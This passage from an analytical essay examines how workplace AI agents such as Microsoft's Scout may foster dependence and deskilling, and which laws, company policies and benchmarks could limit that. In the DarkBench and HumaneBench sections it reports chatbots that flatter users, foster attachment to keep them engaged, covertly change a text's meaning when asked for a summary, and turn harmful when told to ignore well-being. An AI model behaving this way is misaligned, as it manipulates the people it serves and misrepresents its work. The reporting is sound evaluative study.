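Losing a skill isn't always harmful. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They don't count this as disempowerment, because the person can still see the world accurately and go where they want. They also point out that deferring to someone else can be healthy. Most patients, for example, would rather have a doctor choose their antibiotic.

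Delegation can also make room for better work. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports a survey of 331 Microsoft software developers about what AI had made possible for them. While 45 per cent described doing familiar work faster, 36.9 per cent described work that had been beyond them before, and 12.4 per cent described new kinds of work, such as directing agents. The question invited positive answers, and the respondents worked for a company that sells AI, so the results may overstate the benefits. Still, an assessment of AI's effect on skill should count what people learn to do as well as what they lose.

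This argument is right for much office work. Ruth doesn't need to be good at scheduling to see that a meeting is at the wrong time. If she forgets how to find a free hour in six calendars, she probably won't miss the skill, and she can relearn it in an afternoon.

The comparison with a calculator is weaker when the user needs the skill to check the result. Hardly anyone checks a calculator by long division, because calculators are almost never wrong. An agent can enter an invoice in the wrong account and describe what it did fluently and confidently, and only someone who understands the accounts will notice. Choudhuri makes a similar point about programming, where AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work. Agents may eventually do some of these tasks so reliably that checking them is a waste of time. Until then, an accountant who forgets accounting can't catch the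 agent's mistakes, which is a much greater loss than Ruth's.

The comparison also weakens when the provider profits from reliance. A calculator's maker earns nothing extra when its owner does more sums, but Microsoft may profit from each extra task under usage billing. A secretary also benefits from being indispensable, so profit alone doesn't make reliance harmful. It becomes a problem when the provider also decides what the user sees and the user can't easily tell good service from bad. A boss can at least ask a secretary to explain a scheduling decision, and the secretary doesn't work for a company that makes money from extra meetings.

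A paper map shows every road and leaves the choice of route to the driver, while a navigation app picks the route. Most drivers are happy with that because they have already chosen the destination. Deciding which emails deserve an answer is more like choosing the destination, and people may hand that decision to an agent without noticing the difference.

Secretaries and junior staff also learn from the work that others delegate to them. Many managers began by taking minutes and preparing figures. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* argues that the data companies now collect on AI use are much better at showing how people apply existing skills than whether anyone is acquiring new ones. The people who can check an agent's accounts today learned by preparing accounts themselves. An office that gives all of that work to agents could seem fine for years, then have nobody who can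 check the accounts once those people retire.

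## Laws, company policies and tests that could limit habit-forming design

Laws on addictive design would give little help to an office that can no longer check what its agent reports. Most of these laws protect children or consumers, but employers buy Scout. Company policies cover more people, but companies usually judge their own compliance.

### The Digital Services Act and TikTok

The European Union has the most advanced case against habit-forming design. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they create, including risks to users' mental well-being. The European Commission supervises these companies and can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover.

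On 6 February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken this law. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the Commission objects to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommendations. It says TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often people opened the app and how long minors spent on it at night, and offered screen-time tools that were too easy to dismiss. The Commission wants TikTok to change its basic design, for instance by disabling infinite scroll over time and introducing effective screen breaks. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

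Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, describes two further sets of preliminary findings, one in July about minors and one on 6 November about the "For You" feed. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the concern is that the feed shows people more of whatever they interact with, even if that is content about sadness or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials told journalists this was EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. TikTok can still contest the evidence, and by early December the Commission had announced neither a final decision nor a fine.

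These DSA duties don't apply to Scout, the agent that Microsoft staff wanted people to depend on, because it works inside one company's mail and files and has far fewer than 45 million users. They do apply to Microsoft's Bing and LinkedIn, including the LinkedIn feed, whose rising viewing time Nadella reported to investors.

The Commission's warning signs would also work badly for an always-on agent, because frequent visits and late-night use don't measure how much people rely on software that works while they sleep.

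The DSA comes closest to regulating an AI assistant in the case of ChatGPT. On 31 August the Commission designated it a very large online search engine, which gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) think there is a case that ordinary chat counts as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but the question is open. It matters for habit-forming design because people are more likely to become attached to a chatbot by confiding in it than by using it to search.

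### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that this proposal and the KIDS Act, a September proposal on children's safety online, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative parts. Neither proposal is law yet. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on the Digital Fairness Act, which would apply 12 months after entering into force, according to *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026). National authorities would enforce it, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover for widespread violations.

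Article 17, on addictive design, would require a service to let users switch off features that its maker designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably have foreseen would do so (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). Because the article covers foreseeable effects, a regulator would not have to find a document showing that the maker intended to encourage compulsive use. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and certain AI interactions among the features covered.

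The proposal also treats a decision to keep using a service as a "transactional decision", according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). Consumer law has traditionally been about purchases, but under this definition a company could treat someone unfairly by manipulating them into staying for another hour, even if they spent no money.

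Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), thinks an off switch leaves too much to users. The Commission considered requiring companies to disable these features by default but rejected the idea, partly because it worried about disrupting business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal expects a repeat of cookie banners, with confusing settings that irritate people until somebody proposes weakening the law. The Commission itself found that TikTok's existing screen-time tools barely helped, which supports the objection to relying on users.

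The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank partly funded by technology companies, calls "addictive design" a made-up category. It says no clinical evidence shows that the listed features cause addiction, and asks whether a ban on encouraging "excessive" use would also cover books and television. ITIF is right that social media addiction is not a recognized disorder, and the evidence on individual features is thin. But people can use a product more than they want to without being ill, as the "Digital Addiction" experiment showed, and an off switch is a mild remedy for that. Books also differ from these products because a reader can stop without having to find a setting.

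The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would not apply to Scout when it is used for work. The act covers "business-to-consumer commercial practices", and the law it would replace defines a consumer as someone acting outside their trade or profession. That definition excludes an employee using Scout at work, and also a freelance accountant who pays for it personally. The act would apply if Microsoft sold the same agent to households for managing school runs and electricity bills.

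Extending the act to workplaces would close only part of the gap, because Article 17 is about compulsive use. A person who has handed 15 chores to an agent and looks at it for ten minutes a day depends on it but does not use it compulsively. Switching off the alerts would not reduce that dependence.

### Laws that could reach an employee

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. The ban protects everyone, including employees, not just consumers. National authorities enforce it, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

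However, an authority has to show that the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A companion app that talked a suicidal user out of seeking help might meet this test. An agent that sends a few unnecessary alerts almost certainly would not. Neither would one that employees rely on because it handles expenses well, since being useful is not a manipulative technique. The ban does cover manipulative techniques that a company did not intend to be harmful, because distorting people's behavior can be either the objective or the effect.

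California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them to take a break at least every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

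An early version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. Legislators removed that clause before passing the bill. They also excluded bots that companies use only for purposes such as business operations or productivity, so the law does not cover Scout, even if an employee becomes attached to it.

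The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices even without a law specifically about addiction. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the owner of Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm and make money from engagement. Microsoft was not among them, and such orders collect information without accusing anyone. The FTC has since opened a separate consumer protection probe of OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed both companies (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Nothing reported about either inquiry concerns workplace agents.

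The FTC could in theory investigate Scout, because it has treated small businesses as consumers in earlier cases. Microsoft told the public that Scout's focus was "not encouraging dependency". If records showed that the team was still designing for dependency, the FTC could ask whether that statement had deceived buyers. The case would probably be weak, because the FTC would need to show that a vague phrase in a press statement mattered to buyers' decisions.

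The EU's Data Act may do more for Scout's customers than any of these laws. Since September 2025, it has required cloud providers to help customers move to a competitor and take their data with them, and from 12 January 2027 it bans charges for switching. It protects business customers as well as consumers. Autopilot runs in the cloud, so the law probably covers at least some of what a company has built up in it. That could make switching easier without anyone having to prove that the product is addictive. But the right belongs to the company that signed the contract, so an employee who changes jobs still leaves the agent's memory behind.

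### Commitments from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft

Anthropic's policy is the most specific about reliance. In January 2026 the company published a constitution, a document on how its general-access Claude models should behave and why. Under the constitution, Claude should not flatter people or foster engagement or reliance that is against their real interests. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it "on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve their programming should get a different kind of help. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support too.

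Anthropic uses the constitution in training, so it can affect how Claude behaves. The company also measures some of the result. It publishes sycophancy tests for new models, and several of its researchers worked on Sharma and colleagues' study of 1.5 million Claude conversations. But a sycophancy score doesn't measure whether people endorse their reliance on Claude. Claude also usually sees only one conversation, so it may have no way to know that someone asking for a spreadsheet formula has asked for the same one every week.

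In its August 2025 post *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, OpenAI wrote, "Our goal isn't to hold your attention", and said success meant that people left having done what they came for. It also said it looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as a sign that the product is useful. The promise about attention is therefore compatible with the target OpenAI set that autumn for more daily users.

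OpenAI has gone further on emotional reliance. In October 2025 it said it had trained GPT-5 to respond better to people who were becoming too attached to ChatGPT, and that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. In a test of difficult conversations of this kind, the updated model behaved as OpenAI wanted 97 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent, though OpenAI wrote the test and chose what counted as a good answer. It also estimated that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's commitment not to optimize for time spent, because they can't see what it rewards in training or which version of a feature it keeps after a trial.

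Microsoft has six responsible AI principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. None mentions habit or dependence. But the internal standard that puts them into practice, which Microsoft published in 2022, requires teams to design certain systems so that people stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on their output. This is a good rule for an accountant who might approve a wrong figure, but it doesn't keep accountants from forgetting how to produce the figure themselves.

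In its response to the leak, which Simons published, Microsoft cited these principles and denied that Scout encourages dependency, but it gave no measure to support the denial. Microsoft does evaluate whether Scout completes tasks and matches what users meant, but it has not said that it measures dependence or that it trained any model to avoid it. Of the three companies, it has therefore offered the least support for its promise, although it is the only one whose staff wrote a plan to make people depend on the product.

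Some of Anthropic's training may affect Scout anyway, because users can choose Claude models in it. A model that avoids flattery in ordinary conversation should still avoid some of it in Scout. But Anthropic doesn't decide how often the agent sends alerts or whether users can export its memory, and those decisions have more effect on whether users become dependent.

### DarkBench and later tests

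*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known independent test of manipulative chatbot behavior. Designers call a manipulative feature of a website a dark pattern, such as a cancel button that is nearly impossible to find. The researchers looked for equivalents in language models, using 660 prompts in six categories:

- Brand bias, or favoring the developer's own products
- User retention, or posing as a friend to keep the person attached
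- Sycophancy
- Anthropomorphism, or suggesting that the model has feelings or a life
- Harmful generation
- Sneaking, or changing the meaning of a text when the user asked only for a rewrite or summary

They gave the prompts to 14 models from five companies and had three other language models judge the answers. On average, 48 per cent of answers contained the dark pattern the prompt tested for, with rates for individual models ranging from 30 to 61 per cent. Sneaking was the most common pattern, at 79 per cent, and sycophancy was the least common, at 13 per cent. In the user retention category, Llama 3 70B showed the pattern in 97 per cent of its answers.

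These numbers are weak evidence of how often users meet dark patterns, because the researchers wrote the prompts to provoke them. A prompt in the retention category might be a lonely person asking the chatbot to be their friend, and many people would think a warm answer was kind. Each test was also a single exchange, which is too short to show attachment forming over weeks. One of the judges was a Claude model, which may have affected the finding that Claude models had the lowest rates. All 14 models are now well out of date.

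HumaneBench, which the group Building Humane Technology released in November 2025, addresses engagement more directly. It tested 15 newer models in 800 situations, such as a user who has been chatting for hours and is neglecting other things, and scored whether the answers respected the person's time and long-term interests. Nearly all the models did badly on respect for attention, often encouraging more conversation. When the researchers repeated the test with an instruction to disregard people's well-being, most of the models became actively harmful.

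The second result is more useful for judging Scout, because Scout adds its own instructions to its model. The models HumaneBench tested are also about a year old. SPINE, by Tang and colleagues, tested models from 2026 and found frequent collapses under pressure, but it covers only sycophancy.

A benchmark for work agents would need different situations. One test could give an agent an inbox with nothing urgent in it and count the alerts it sends. Another could have a user ask to move to a rival product and check whether the agent hands over its instructions or suggests staying. These tests would measure only the agent's behavior, so finding out how the agent has affected its users would require taking it away and observing them without it.

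### An experiment that pauses the agent

In a hypothetical trial, a company with 600 willing employees gives an agent to 400 of them, chosen at random, and asks the other 200 to wait. Six months later, it pauses the agent for a random half of the users for four weeks. That leaves 200 employees who kept the agent, 200 who lost it and 200 who never had it. Graders who don't know which group anyone is in count the tasks each employee finishes correctly, and employees rate their own distress from 0 to 10.

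| Measure | Kept the agent | Paused, week 1 | Paused, week 4 | Never had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished correctly per week | 25 | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| Distress | 3.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

A simpler study would compare only the people who kept the agent with those who lost it. In the first week it would find a gap of eight tasks, which Microsoft could present as proof of value and a critic as proof of dependence. The group that never had the agent makes it possible to split the gap:

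kept − paused = (kept − never had) + (never had − paused)

In week 1, that gives 8 = 5 + 3. People complete five more tasks a week with the agent than without one. The other three are lost because people had relied on the agent, since those who lost it complete three fewer tasks than colleagues who never used it. By week 4, the sum is 6 = 5 + 1. Two of those three tasks have been recovered, so that loss was probably due to disruption, such as having to rebuild a calendar by hand. The one still missing could be due to a lost skill.

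The week-4 loss could also be due to chance. If the number of tasks per person has a standard deviation of 6, the standard error of the difference between two groups of 200 is 6 × √(2/200) = 0.6. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the loss runs from about −0.2 to 2.2 tasks, which includes zero. To detect a loss of one task reliably, the company would need roughly 560 people in each group.

At the end of the pause, the researchers give each worker $100 and ask for the most they would pay out of it to have the agent back for another week. They draw a price at random. Anyone who named at least that price pays the drawn price and gets the agent, and everyone else keeps the money and waits a week. Workers can only lose by naming a false figure, so they have a reason to be honest.

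People will pay for a product they crave as well as one they find useful, so the researchers also ask whether people are happy to rely on the agent as much as they did. Suppose 150 of the 200 would pay at least $20, and of these, 120 are happy with their reliance and 30 wish they relied on it less. The 30 are the people to worry about, and the researchers could not have identified them from retention or willingness to pay alone.

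The experiment has several weak points. Paused workers may use ChatGPT or ask a colleague to do a task for them, which would hide part of the loss. They also know the agent is coming back, so they can put off tedious work for a month. A four-week pause may also miss quarterly tasks. Workers on a fixed salary might refuse to pay anything for a tool that mainly saves their employer money. Those who fear their manager will see their answers may say they are happy with whatever the company bought.

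A deeper problem with the question about reliance is that using a product for six months can change what people want. It would help to ask the same people, before they start using the agent, how much they would want to rely on it, though some will later change their minds for good reasons.

Pausing an agent can also do damage, for example if nobody follows up on unpaid invoices. Managers would have to lower targets for the month, and somebody would need a list of every job that had stopped, which would be useful in itself.

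A company that has already given the agent to everyone can't form the third group. Autopilot began reaching early-access customers only in November, so Microsoft and its customers could still run a study like this. Microsoft also has far more than 600 employees to ask.

### Design choices and their costs

Letting users export an agent's memory would be the most direct way to make switching easier. The agent could store its memories, skills and automations in a documented format that another agent can read. This would create a security risk, since the file might also hold clients' secrets. A company could let people export their working preferences but not facts about clients, but software would sometimes confuse the two, so somebody would have to check. The vendor would also lose some customers who now stay only because leaving is a nuisance.

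EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) recommends that features which encourage people to spend time or money stay off until the user chooses them. By default, a work agent could send two summaries a day and no other alerts except for approvals and emergencies. If the agent now interrupts someone 12 times a day for two minutes each, and each summary takes five minutes to read, the change saves 14 minutes a day. But a message that the agent wrongly considers routine may wait for hours. Fewer people would also discover useful features, since most never open the settings. That would be a loss to users, and it would lower the usage figures that a product team shows its managers.

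Users could also set rules that the agent has to follow. A trainee might tell it to explain reconciliations but never do them, and a manager might choose to write all messages to bereaved colleagues without it. The agent could ask every few months whether these rules still suit the person. Setting rules takes effort, and people are bad at predicting which skills they will miss. The rules also work only if the employer agrees, because a trainee who has to process 80 claims a day will not have time to learn slowly.

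The last option is to judge the agent by finished tasks instead of chats or daily users. A team could count an expense claim only if the finance system accepted it and nobody had to correct it within a month. The team would then get no credit for heartbeats that do nothing or for needless alerts. But teams would be tempted to count one report as five tasks, and some of the most valuable things an agent does, such as deciding not to interrupt, don't look like tasks. The measure would also reward an agent for taking over as much work as possible, even when the user is a trainee who wants to learn the job.
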